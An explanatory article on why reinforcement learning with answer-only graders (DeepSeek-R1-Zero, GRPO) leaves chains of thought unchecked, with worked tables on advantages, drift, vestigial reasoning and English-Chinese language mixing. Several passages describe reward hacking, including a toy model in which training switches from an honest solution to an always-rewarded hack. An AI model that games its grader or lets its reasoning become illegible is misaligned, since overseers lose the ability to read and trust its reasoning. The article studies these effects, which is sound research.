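# Why rewards that check only the final answer allow incoherent reasoning in language models

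## What is an answer-checking grader, and how does it train a model to reason?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Researchers call this *sampling*. Because of sampling, a model given the same question sixteen times will usually produce sixteen different outputs, some right and some wrong. The training method described below depends on that variation.

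Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out intermediate working, called a *chain of thought* or chain, before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain answered "sugar cube" and then defended it line by line. A model with a chain went through the clues, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee beans.

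A developer can teach a model to write chains by training it to imitate worked solutions, which is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The developer can also let the model attempt questions, check only its final answers, and make the outputs that ended correctly more likely. The program that checks the answers is called an *answer-checking grader*. It compares the final answer with a reference or runs tests on it, and does not check the chain. The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper that September.

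### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers refine language models, introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts it shifts towards the choices that brought reward, and it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, although nobody programmed that rule.

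A language model starts reinforcement learning with much more ability than the thermostat, because *pre-training* on a huge body of text has already produced a *base model* that can continue a maths problem with something resembling a solution. But while the thermostat receives a reward at every moment, a language model normally receives a single number for a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long. This is a *sparse reward*. If the number depends only on the final answer, it is also an *outcome reward*.

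Reinforcement learning with an answer-checking grader is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Lambert was on the team that coined the term, and his examples show how simple the grader can be. Asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a model adds the eight primes and puts 77 in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. The grader uses a text-search pattern to extract the boxed answer, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and returns 1 if it finds 77. For code, the grader runs the submitted function. A Fibonacci function, for example, must return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A common rule gives 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.

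### What DeepSeek rewarded

DeepSeek began with its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the reward as the sum of two equally weighted parts. The *accuracy reward* is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The model earns the *format reward* by putting its reasoning inside a designated pair of tags. In a short template before every question, the researchers told the model to give its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own tags, but did not specify what the reasoning should contain.

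The questions had to suit the grader. Guo and colleagues' supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, lists them by type:

| Type of question | Number | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, from exams to olympiads | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation against the reference |
| Programming competitions | 17,000 | The program, against hidden test cases |
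| Bug fixes from real software projects | 8,000 | The corrected code, against unit tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | The chosen option |
| Logic puzzles and brain teasers | 15,000 | An option or a number |

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. In a proof the steps are the answer, so a program that compares final answers has nothing to compare. A computer can more easily check a proof written in a formal language, which is why *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, uses a formal-verification program as the grader. That program still checks only the finished proof, not the chain of thought that came before it. Multiple-choice science questions are much easier to check, but they offer only four to eight options, so a blind guess earns the full accuracy reward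 between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

DeepSeek could instead have used a *learned reward model*, a second neural network trained to score outputs, either as a whole or step by step. Guo and colleagues rejected both kinds, mainly because of *reward hacking*, in which training finds outputs that score well without being good. They had observed that neural reward models are prone to this in long training runs, and they add that retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process. When the company later trained DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, it did use learned models to score helpfulness and harmlessness. It applied those preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

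DeepSeek also deliberately left the content of the chain unconstrained. Guo and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover, so they skipped SFT as well. They argue that solutions written by people often leave out the parts where the writer checks a result or abandons a bad idea, so a model that imitates them has little chance to learn those habits. They present this as a hypothesis, and it is a reasonable one. DeepSeek chose the unconstrained chain for the sake of performance and accepted some loss of readability. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain, for example.

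### One training step

Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions. The current model produced 16 outputs per question, 512 in total, each with its own chain and answer. An output could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and twice that from step 8,200 onwards. The grader gave each output a reward. The training algorithm then adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and the next step began with the slightly changed model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million graded outputs.

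What turns rewards into adjustments is an algorithm called *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in its role as a chooser of actions.) GRPO scores each output against the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $G$ is the number of outputs in the group (16 for R1-Zero), $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\mu$ is the group's average reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards are spread. The *advantage* of output $i$, written $A_i$, is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations.

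Suppose that all 16 outputs use the tags properly. The format reward then adds the same amount to each of them and drops out when the formula subtracts the average, so only the accuracy reward is left to make a difference. The advantages depend on nothing but how many of the 16 answers are right:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct output | Advantage of each wrong output |
|---|---|---|
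| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a lone correct answer to a hard question but barely reinforces each correct answer to an easy one. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so *Structure Over Scale* (2026), which still uses the same formula, adds a small constant to the denominator.) To avoid such groups, Lambert reports, many developers first discard questions that the starting model solves almost always or almost never, and keep those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

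The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It does so token by token, but every token in an output has the same advantage (*Self-Distilled Reasoner*, 2026). In *GRAIL*, Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) object that flawed steps and filler words therefore receive updates as strong as those for valid inferences. They propose giving more weight to tokens to which the final answer is more sensitive.

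An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), can in principle assign different credit to different tokens. It trains a second network, the *value model*, to predict the eventual reward from each point in the output. Guo and colleagues give two reasons in their supplement for preferring to do without it. The value model is usually about as large as the model under training, so it adds a lot of computation. Predicting the reward is also nearly impossible for long chains of reasoning, where later text may revise or contradict what came earlier. In their comparison on a mathematics task, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning. GRPO's advantages were mostly that it needed less computation and less tuning.

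Two further terms limit how far a training step can move the model. One caps the benefit of changing an output's probability by a large factor in a single update. The other is a small penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, an earlier copy of the model itself. Apart from the format reward, this penalty is the only part of the procedure that depends on the wording of the chain, and it measures resemblance to the earlier model's outputs, whether or not those made sense. The penalty was also weak, because DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. According to Lambert, many later developers have removed it.

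### What the training achieved

Guo and colleagues tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Voting among several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the human competitors' average. The outputs also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and more of them contained passages in which the model went back over its work, often introduced by the word "wait".

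Much of this depended on the base model. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer reviewed the *Nature* paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method needs a model that already guesses fairly well. If the right answer is among the fifteen or so that the model is likely to produce, training can make it the most likely one. If the model never produces the right answer, it gets no reward to learn from. Kambhampati also cautions that a fixed set of contest problems can't be used to distinguish reasoning from recall, since a model may have seen the answers in its pre-training text. Recall alone seems unlikely to explain a rise of 62 points in a model that began at 15.6%, although training could have made half-remembered answers easier to produce. The AIME test checks final answers, just as the training did,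 so the score measures how often the model answers correctly, not the quality of its reasoning chains.

The scores are now out of date, but developers still use the method. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called the model "quite influential" in that year's work on reinforcement learning. In the recipes that Lambert describes for 2026, developers often train several specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, and then merge their skills into one model. RLVR is one of many stages in these recipes, and most users never encounter a model whose only post-training was RLVR. R1-Zero is useful to study because so little later training altered the effects of the outcome reward.

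### Three properties of a chain

Kambhampati warns against inferring from a correct answer that the model followed a correct process. It helps to split this inference into separate claims about the chain.

A chain is *legible* if a human or another model can follow it. The riddle chain that Bengio and colleagues quote is legible because it is in ordinary English and goes through the clues in order.

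A chain is *valid* if each step follows from what came before. The chain in the same example is not valid. Just before choosing coffee beans, the model writes, in effect, that the pencil and the candle fit well because being up high and being drowned are not important to them. But that is a reason they fit badly. The answer is still correct, so an answer-checking grader would have given it a 1. An output with a correct answer and an invalid chain is a *false positive*.

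A model *relies on* a chain if cutting or altering the chain would change the model's answer. An experimenter has to make such a change to find out, because reading the chain can't show how the model reached its answer. The model may have arrived at coffee beans by way of the pencil and the candle, or the riddle alone may have been enough to make "coffee" the most likely answer.

Reasoning can have some of these properties without the others, in most combinations. A derivation that switches between two languages may be valid but hard to follow for anyone who reads only one of them. A tidy textbook proof may have no influence on the answer printed below it. "Incoherent" reasoning can therefore mean a chain that nobody can understand or a chain whose steps do not follow from one another, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. R1-Zero's grader measured none of the three properties.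 Its accuracy reward depended on the final answer and its format reward on the tags, so changing the reasoning text would not have changed the score if the answer and tags stayed the same.

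## Why does such a grader leave incoherent reasoning unpunished?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters to raise its average reward. A chain of thought can affect that average only through the answer that follows it.

### The chain's place in the reward

For a question $q$, let $z$ be the chain a model writes and $y$ the answer it gives afterwards. The model writes the chain with probability $\pi(z \mid q)$ and then gives the answer with probability $\pi(y \mid q, z)$. The grader returns $r(y)$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward on this question is

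$$J = \sum_z \pi(z \mid q) \sum_y \pi(y \mid q, z)\, r(y) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid q)\, s(z)$$

where $s(z)$ is the probability that the model answers correctly after writing the chain $z$. The wording of the chain affects $J$ only through $s(z)$. Suppose the model answers correctly 70% of the time after a lucid derivation, and also 70% of the time after a page of gibberish. Both chains then earn an average reward of 0.7, and a model that wrote the gibberish instead of the derivation would do exactly as well.

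The value of $s(z)$ depends on how the chain affects the model that wrote it, and a human reader might find the same chain useless. *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* describes this as reasoning whose function is to persuade the model itself. Good reasoning in the ordinary sense would persuade many different readers, but the reward does not depend on other readers. The essay also argues that many chains lead to a correct answer and most of them are unintelligible, so there is no reason to expect a model to learn the intelligible ones. But there is some reason to expect this, because training starts from a model that has learned to imitate human writing and can reinforce only the chains that this model samples.

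Developers sometimes choose to leave the reasoning out of other rewards too. When DeepSeek later trained R1 to be helpful, its reward model scored only the final summary because the company wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The harmlessness reward model scored the whole output, including the reasoning.

### Why every token gets the same credit

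To raise the average reward, the training algorithm needs to know in which direction to change the parameters. Researchers call this direction the *policy gradient*. Leaving aside the cap on large changes and the penalty for drifting from a reference model, GRPO estimates it as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $o_1, \dots, o_T$ are the tokens of one output (chain and answer together), and $A$ is that output's advantage. Each term in the sum is the change in the parameters that would make one token more likely at the point where it occurred. The advantage is outside the sum, so it multiplies every term equally, whether the token belongs to the step that solved the problem, a mistake two lines later, a stray Chinese word or the boxed answer.

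The same multiplier affects some tokens much more than others. A model computes a score for each candidate token before drawing one, and the update changes the chosen token's score in proportion to $A(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the token already had. The score of a surprising token with a probability of 0.05, such as a sudden change of language, therefore changes about 950 times as much as that of a routine word with a probability of 0.999, which hardly changes. The surprising token's score rises sharply if the output succeeded and falls sharply if it failed.

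Suppose a model answers one question 16 times, always with the tags in place, and four answers are correct:

| Output | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear solution, correct answer | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Chain in mixed English and Chinese, correct answer | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Nonsensical chain, correct answer | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Clear solution with one slip in the last line, wrong answer | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
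| Other wrong answers | 11 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$, so each correct output has an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$. Training makes the nonsensical chain more likely, applying the same multiplier to it as to the two clear solutions. It also makes the clear solution with the slip less likely, including the sound steps before the last line.

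The grader also gives the same reward whether or not a chain corrects its mistakes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou et al., 2026) distinguishes a step that *breaks* a valid line of reasoning from a later step that *repairs* it. If the final answer is right, a chain without errors, a chain that corrects its error, and a chain that leaves its error uncorrected all get a reward of 1. Most people would accept the first two kinds of chain as good work, and only the third is a false positive.

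When all 16 answers are correct and the model learns nothing from the group, the accuracy reward neither reinforces nor discourages a nonsensical chain of reasoning. Such groups become more common as a model gets better at its training questions.

### When incoherence costs reward

A group of 16 is a small sample. Over thousands of groups, nonsensical reasoning also appears before wrong answers, and training makes those outputs less likely. In the long run, whether training encourages nonsense depends on the average advantage of the outputs that contain it, which depends on how often those outputs are right.

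Suppose that 90% of a model's outputs have clear chains and 30% of those are correct, while the other 10% have nonsensical chains and only 5% of those are correct. Overall accuracy is 27.5%, and the standard deviation is about 0.45. In a large group, the average advantage is about −0.50 for a nonsensical output and +0.06 for a clear one. One in twenty nonsensical outputs is correct and gets a large positive advantage, but the negative advantages of the other nineteen outweigh it. An answer-checking grader can therefore penalise incoherence without measuring it, to the extent that incoherence lowers accuracy. The tie in the first formula holds only between chains that lead to correct answers equally often.

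Extra text can also lower the reward even when it doesn't harm the reasoning, because a chain that hits the limit on output length never reaches an answer. The limit seems to have mattered for R1-Zero, since *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled it. But a few hundred useless tokens don't affect the reward if the chain finishes well short of the limit.

### Measuring what spreads

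Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that describes the responsible training pressures as quantities, to give researchers a shared way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. The paper is mainly about misaligned traits, but a writing habit is also a trait that can become more or less common.

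The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reasoning about what the grader will reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis that the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to dominate at the end. A plausible reason is that a general strategy is reinforced on every type of question, while a narrow trick is reinforced on only one. If the same holds for the way a model writes, varied training could spread a notation that helps a little on every question further than one that helps a lot but only on geometry, and it would not favour a habit that helps nowhere.

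The developer Reflection published an explicit equation for the spread of a behaviour in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It borrows the approach from population genetics. Let $\pi$ now be the share of outputs that show some behaviour, and let $g$ be the difference between their average reward and that of the other outputs, in standard deviations. The average advantage of outputs with the behaviour is then $g(1-\pi)$, and that of the rest is $-g\pi$. Each side gains or loses weight in proportion to its share times its average advantage. Subtracting one from the other gives the rate at which the log-odds $L$ of the behaviour change:

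$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

The constant $\kappa\eta$ describes the speed of learning in a particular training recipe. The behaviour spreads if $g$ is positive, declines if $g$ is negative, and stays at its initial frequency if $g$ is close to zero. In the example above, nonsense has a $g$ of about −0.56, so it declines. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ makes selection very slow for rare behaviours. By this equation, a harmful habit in one output in a thousand loses log-odds about 250 times more slowly than an equally harmful habit in half of outputs. Occasional nonsense could therefore survive a long training run even if it lowers accuracy.

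Reflection tested the approach on its own training runs. It fitted the learning constant on a single run and used a related equation to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best reward the starting model could reach in several tries. With the same constant and measurements taken only before training, the behaviour equation also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would spread or decline under different reward functions. The company used such forecasts to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting. This is good evidence that selection in reinforcement learning is regular enough to forecast. But the misbehaviours were ones that a grader could detect, and the 318 runs tested gains in reward, so neither result directly tests whether behaviours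 with a $g$ of zero neither spread nor decline.

### Three routes for odd text

The simplest reason for odd text to spread is that an abbreviation, a private notation or a word from another language may make this model more likely to answer correctly, even if no human reader can see why. In that case, $g$ in the equation is positive. The text should then become more common in every training run that starts from the same model, and removing it from the finished model's chains should lower accuracy.

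Odd text may also have no effect on the answer. Because the software samples each token at random, such text is as likely to appear in an output that will succeed as in one that will fail, and over enough samples the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out. They don't cancel exactly in any one update, and the accuracy reward does nothing to reverse a chance increase, so the frequency of the text drifts.

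Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this. In its simplest simulation, a model chooses among three behaviours, two of which earn the same high reward while the third earns less. Twenty runs began with the two high-reward behaviours equally likely but ended with very different mixtures of them. Larger batches and smaller learning steps reduced the differences between runs.

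If one of the two starts out more common, chance is no longer needed. The size of each update is the behaviour's probability times its advantage. The advantages are equal, so the more common behaviour grows faster, which makes it more common still. Geodesic calls this a *rich-get-richer* effect. Suppose that a model begins with 20% clear correct solutions, 5% mixed-language correct solutions and 75% failures. Without sampling noise, Geodesic's equation gives these shares as training proceeds:

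| All correct outputs | Clear and correct | Mixed-language and correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (start) | 20% | 5% | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | 43% | 7% | 6 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 5% | 16 to 1 |
| 99% | 97% | 2% | 51 to 1 |

The share of mixed-language solutions grows at first as failures become rarer, then shrinks as clear solutions replace them, even though both kinds of solution receive the same reward. If their starting shares were reversed, the clear solutions would decline instead.

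This seems to contradict Reflection's equation, in which a behaviour with no advantage stays at its initial frequency. The two differ in how they treat failures. The table puts all failures in a single category with no style, so each style of success competes with them as well as with the other style. In Reflection's equation, if mixed-language chains fail exactly as often as clear ones, $g$ is zero and their share does not change. Real training probably lies somewhere in between, because a model's parameters do not neatly separate how it writes from what it concludes. Geodesic stresses that its simulations do not prove that language models behave this way.

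In another of Geodesic's simulations, the model had two internal ways of reaching a decision that produced the same behaviour on the training task but not on a new one. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two had indistinguishable records on the training task and diverged only on the new one. A developer who watches only the reward during training might likewise miss a change in how a model reasons.

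The remaining route is that training reinforces odd text because it appears in successful outputs. Researchers call such text *vestigial reasoning*, after organs that have lost their function but persist in the body. The pushes on useless text cancel out over time, so appearing in successful outputs is not enough to make it spread reliably. But text can be useful at first and lose its use later. Suppose a model is learning to multiply. Early on it gets 23 × 4 right only when it writes out 20 × 4 = 80 and 3 × 4 = 12, so training reinforces these lines. Later it learns to produce 92 directly. The lines now make no difference, but no penalty removes them. If the model then starts to write 3 × 4 = 14 and still answers 92, the grader does not penalise that either. A useful step can therefore become incoherent without the model ever being rewarded for incoherence.

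A model can also carry a habit from tasks where it is useful to tasks where it is not, because the same parameters produce its behavior on both. Reflection saw this outside the chain of thought when it trained Beam on tasks that sometimes required asking a simulated user for missing information. Afterwards Beam also asked unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversations, and the company had to add penalties to stop it. Reinforcing a style of reasoning on hard problems could similarly lead a model to use it on easy ones, where it does nothing.

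The three routes make different predictions:

| | Text that helps | Neutral text that drifts | Vestigial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs from the same model | It rises in all of them | Its final level varies, and an early lead may grow | It rises wherever it is useful at first |
| Removing it halfway through training | Accuracy falls | Little change | Accuracy falls if it still has a use |
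| Removing it after training | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
| A mild penalty on it during training | Accuracy may suffer | It declines at little cost | It declines at little cost once it has lost its use |

A test on a finished model can therefore show whether odd text helps, but researchers need copies of the model saved during training, or several runs, to tell drift from vestigial reasoning. Cutting pieces out of a chain may also lower the model's accuracy a little just because the model wasn't trained on chains with gaps.

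It is hard to tell from a word's frequency why it became more common during training, as R1-Zero's use of "wait" shows. The model suddenly began writing the word more often during training. In one example, an intermediate version was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "wait" three times in a row, labeled this an "aha moment" and started again from the original equation. The word may have helped by setting off a useful check, or it may equally have spread together with the checking and contributed nothing itself.

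### What holds the style in place

If the accuracy reward doesn't depend on style, the starting model largely determines the style. Under Reflection's equation, a behaviour with a share of zero can't grow, however useful it would be. The company ran into this limit when it wanted Beam to admit that it did not know an answer. The starting model rarely did so, and Reflection had to teach it with examples, two thirds of which were abstentions, before reinforcement learning could strengthen the behaviour. The same limit protects readability, because a base model trained on human text rarely produces pure gibberish, and gibberish therefore rarely precedes a correct answer.

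How rarely a model produces unlikely tokens depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the draw of tokens is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero at 1 but used 0.7 for the second reinforcement learning stage of R1, because higher temperatures at that stage led to incoherent text. Some incoherence therefore comes from the sampling rather than the reward.

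A model's initial habits can delay a change of style without preventing it. Geodesic also simulated a choice between an honest solution that works 80% of the time and a hack that always works. When the hack was rare enough at the start, the model learned the honest solution first, then switched to the hack with enough further training. In the noise-free version of this toy model, training always ends with the best-rewarded behaviour. If clear reasoning led to slightly fewer correct answers than unreadable reasoning, the same dynamics would keep chains of thought readable only for a while.

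The penalty for departing from a reference model looks like a stronger safeguard, because it depends on the text itself. In *DeepSeek-R1* the penalty for an output $o$ is

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{\pi_\theta(o)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{\pi_\theta(o)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, 0.001 for R1-Zero. It is zero when both models find the output equally likely. Taking its derivative shows that it has the same effect as adding $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ to the output's advantage. If the model has come to write an output more readily than the reference model would, the ratio lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty subtracts at most 0.001. The nonsensical chain in the group of 16 would have an advantage of at least 1.731 instead of 1.732.

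The penalty is stronger in the opposite case. If the reference model is a thousand times more likely than the current model to write an output, the penalty adds about 1 to the advantage, which would help bring back a style that is becoming rare. But this can happen only when the current model samples such an output, which it seldom does by then.

The cap on large changes doesn't prevent odd text either, because it applies to every output alike. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set the cap so loosely that a successful output could become eleven times as likely within one update before the cap took effect. DeepSeek had found that a tighter cap cut off the learning signal for many tokens and made the model worse.

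The reference model also changed during training. Every 400 steps, or about every 205,000 graded outputs, a new copy of the model being trained replaced it, which makes 25 replacements before the end of R1-Zero's training. Each replacement reset the penalty to zero and made the model's current habits the new standard. The penalty could slow the model's departure from its recent style, but it put no limit on how far the model could move from the base model over the whole run. On questions that R1-Zero answered correctly all 16 times, the advantages were zero, so the penalty was the only remaining training signal. It favoured the style of a model at most 400 steps old, whether or not that style was still readable.

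## Where does mixed English and Chinese output come from, and does it help?

Mixed language is the easiest kind of odd text to measure in models' chains of thought, because a program can tell Chinese characters from Latin letters without following the argument. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used such a program to count language switches in a range of Chinese models, then tested whether the switches improve the answers. Most of their experiments used Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model that mixed languages on more problems than any other model they examined.

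### What a mixed chain looks like

Li and colleagues describe four patterns in QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning chains. In the examples below, italicized words were in English in the original and the rest were in Chinese.

| Pattern | Example, translated |
|---|---|
| A phrase | For example, when x = 0, the division is *undefined*. |
| A technical term | I remember a method called *polynomial long division*. |
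| A stock formula | *wait a minute*, I have to confirm this conclusion. |
| A full switch when stuck | I may still have to simplify this. Or *maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product* (the chain continues in English) |

The most common switches between the languages are short phrases. Li and colleagues suggest that these make the reasoning more precise or compact. For example, the English word "undefined" has a settled sense in mathematics, while one Chinese expression for it can also mean "meaningless" and another can imply that a definition is still to come. The English word also takes one token instead of the two that each Chinese expression needs. Precision seems the better explanation for a model trained on an outcome reward, because that reward rarely depends on the length of the reasoning.

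The stock English phrases probably come from the training data. A model that has learned from English solutions ending in "Final Answer" may put the same heading under a Chinese derivation. Full switches from one language to the other happen mostly on hard problems, when the model has run into difficulty or noticed an error, and it often fails to solve the problem in the new language too.

A bilingual reader can follow most of this mixed text. In one chain, QwQ-32B-Preview converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates in Chinese, with some English phrases like "positive y-axis", and reaches the right answer by valid steps. Switches from English to Chinese are rarer. In a problem about an invented currency, the model reasons in English, writes a single Chinese line meaning "the consistent result is 6 Trinkets", and returns to English.

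### How mixing changes from one stage of training to the next

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text, which "might be the cause" of its language mixing. DeepSeek also saw mixing while training R1, particularly when the training questions came in several languages. The base model's training text explains why these two languages appear, since a model that had seen no Chinese would produce no Chinese for the reward to reinforce. But it doesn't establish whether training on an outcome reward makes mixing more common.

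To find out, Li and colleagues compared models from successive stages of training. They used MATH500, a set of 500 secondary-school and early university problems, in English and in Chinese translation. Before counting, they stripped out formulas, numbers, function names and the labels of geometric figures, which are the same in both languages. These are the results for the Chinese version:

| Model | Training | Problems with mixing | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
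|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Base model | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
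| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR, SFT and other rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

A simple explanation fits the Qwen models. The base model mixes languages a little because it has read some mixed text. SFT trains it on example answers that are nearly all in one language, and human feedback rewards answers that people like to read, so mixing declines. RLVR removes that pressure, and mixing becomes much more common than before. QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model, mixes languages on far fewer problems, and Li and colleagues suspect that Alibaba added a language constraint.

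The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well. R1-Zero offers the cleanest comparison because it is the only model in the table that went straight from a base model to RLVR, but it mixed languages on fewer problems than its base model did. Li and colleagues set aside the base model's figures because it tends to ramble without stopping, which inflates any count of switches. That is a fair reason to distrust the apparent decline, but without those figures, no pair of models in the table isolates the effect of RLVR. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call their claim that RLVR promotes mixing preliminary.

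R1-Zero also mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. DeepSeek presents mixing as a flaw of R1-Zero, and it added a *language consistency reward* to R1's training to reduce it. This reward equals the share of words in the chain that are in the target language. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. If a model has a 1% chance of switching at each of 100 points, a switch will appear in 63% of its sampled outputs and in none of its greedy ones. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's outputs during training, so it would have seen switches that greedy decoding hides. This would reverse the ranking only if R1-Zero's switches were mostly unlikely tokens while R1's were often the most likely ones. That is possible, since R1 had undergone SFT on reasoning chains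 and could have learned to make particular switches habitually.

Although R1-Zero rarely switched languages, it did worse than R1 on the measure that DeepSeek's reward uses, the share of words in the target language. The last column of the table shows that R1-Zero wrote about twice as large a share of its text outside Chinese as R1 did. Combined with the average output lengths, the figures imply, as a rough estimate, that a mixed R1-Zero chain typically had one passage outside Chinese of well over a hundred tokens, while a mixed R1 chain had about eight of some four tokens each. A reader would find a whole paragraph in the wrong language more disruptive than a few borrowed terms.

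QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on 0.6% of the English problems, and R1 and R1-Zero on none. The mixed output is therefore mostly Chinese reasoning with English in it. If alternating between languages were useful in itself, one would expect English reasoning to include Chinese about as often as Chinese reasoning includes English.

### Mixing within a single training run

Li and colleagues also looked at copies of one model saved at different points in its training. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters. It started as a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and other researchers then trained it further with GRPO. Li and colleagues gave each copy a set of English problems from MATH500:

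| Training step | Outputs that mix | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.69 | none left |

Mixed outputs scored higher at the first four checkpoints, so GRPO would have given them higher advantages on average and made them more common. Reflection's equation for the spread of a behaviour predicts this pattern when $g$ is positive. This pattern is the most direct evidence that an outcome reward can select for mixing.

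This evidence is weak, however. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each row is based on about 64 outputs. If so, the first row compares 16 mixed outputs with 48 others, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The reversal at step 1,200 would depend on only nine single-language outputs, so it is weak evidence too. It is also strange that the model mixed languages on all its English problems when much larger models that imitate R1 never did, so we can't assume that bigger models follow the same course.

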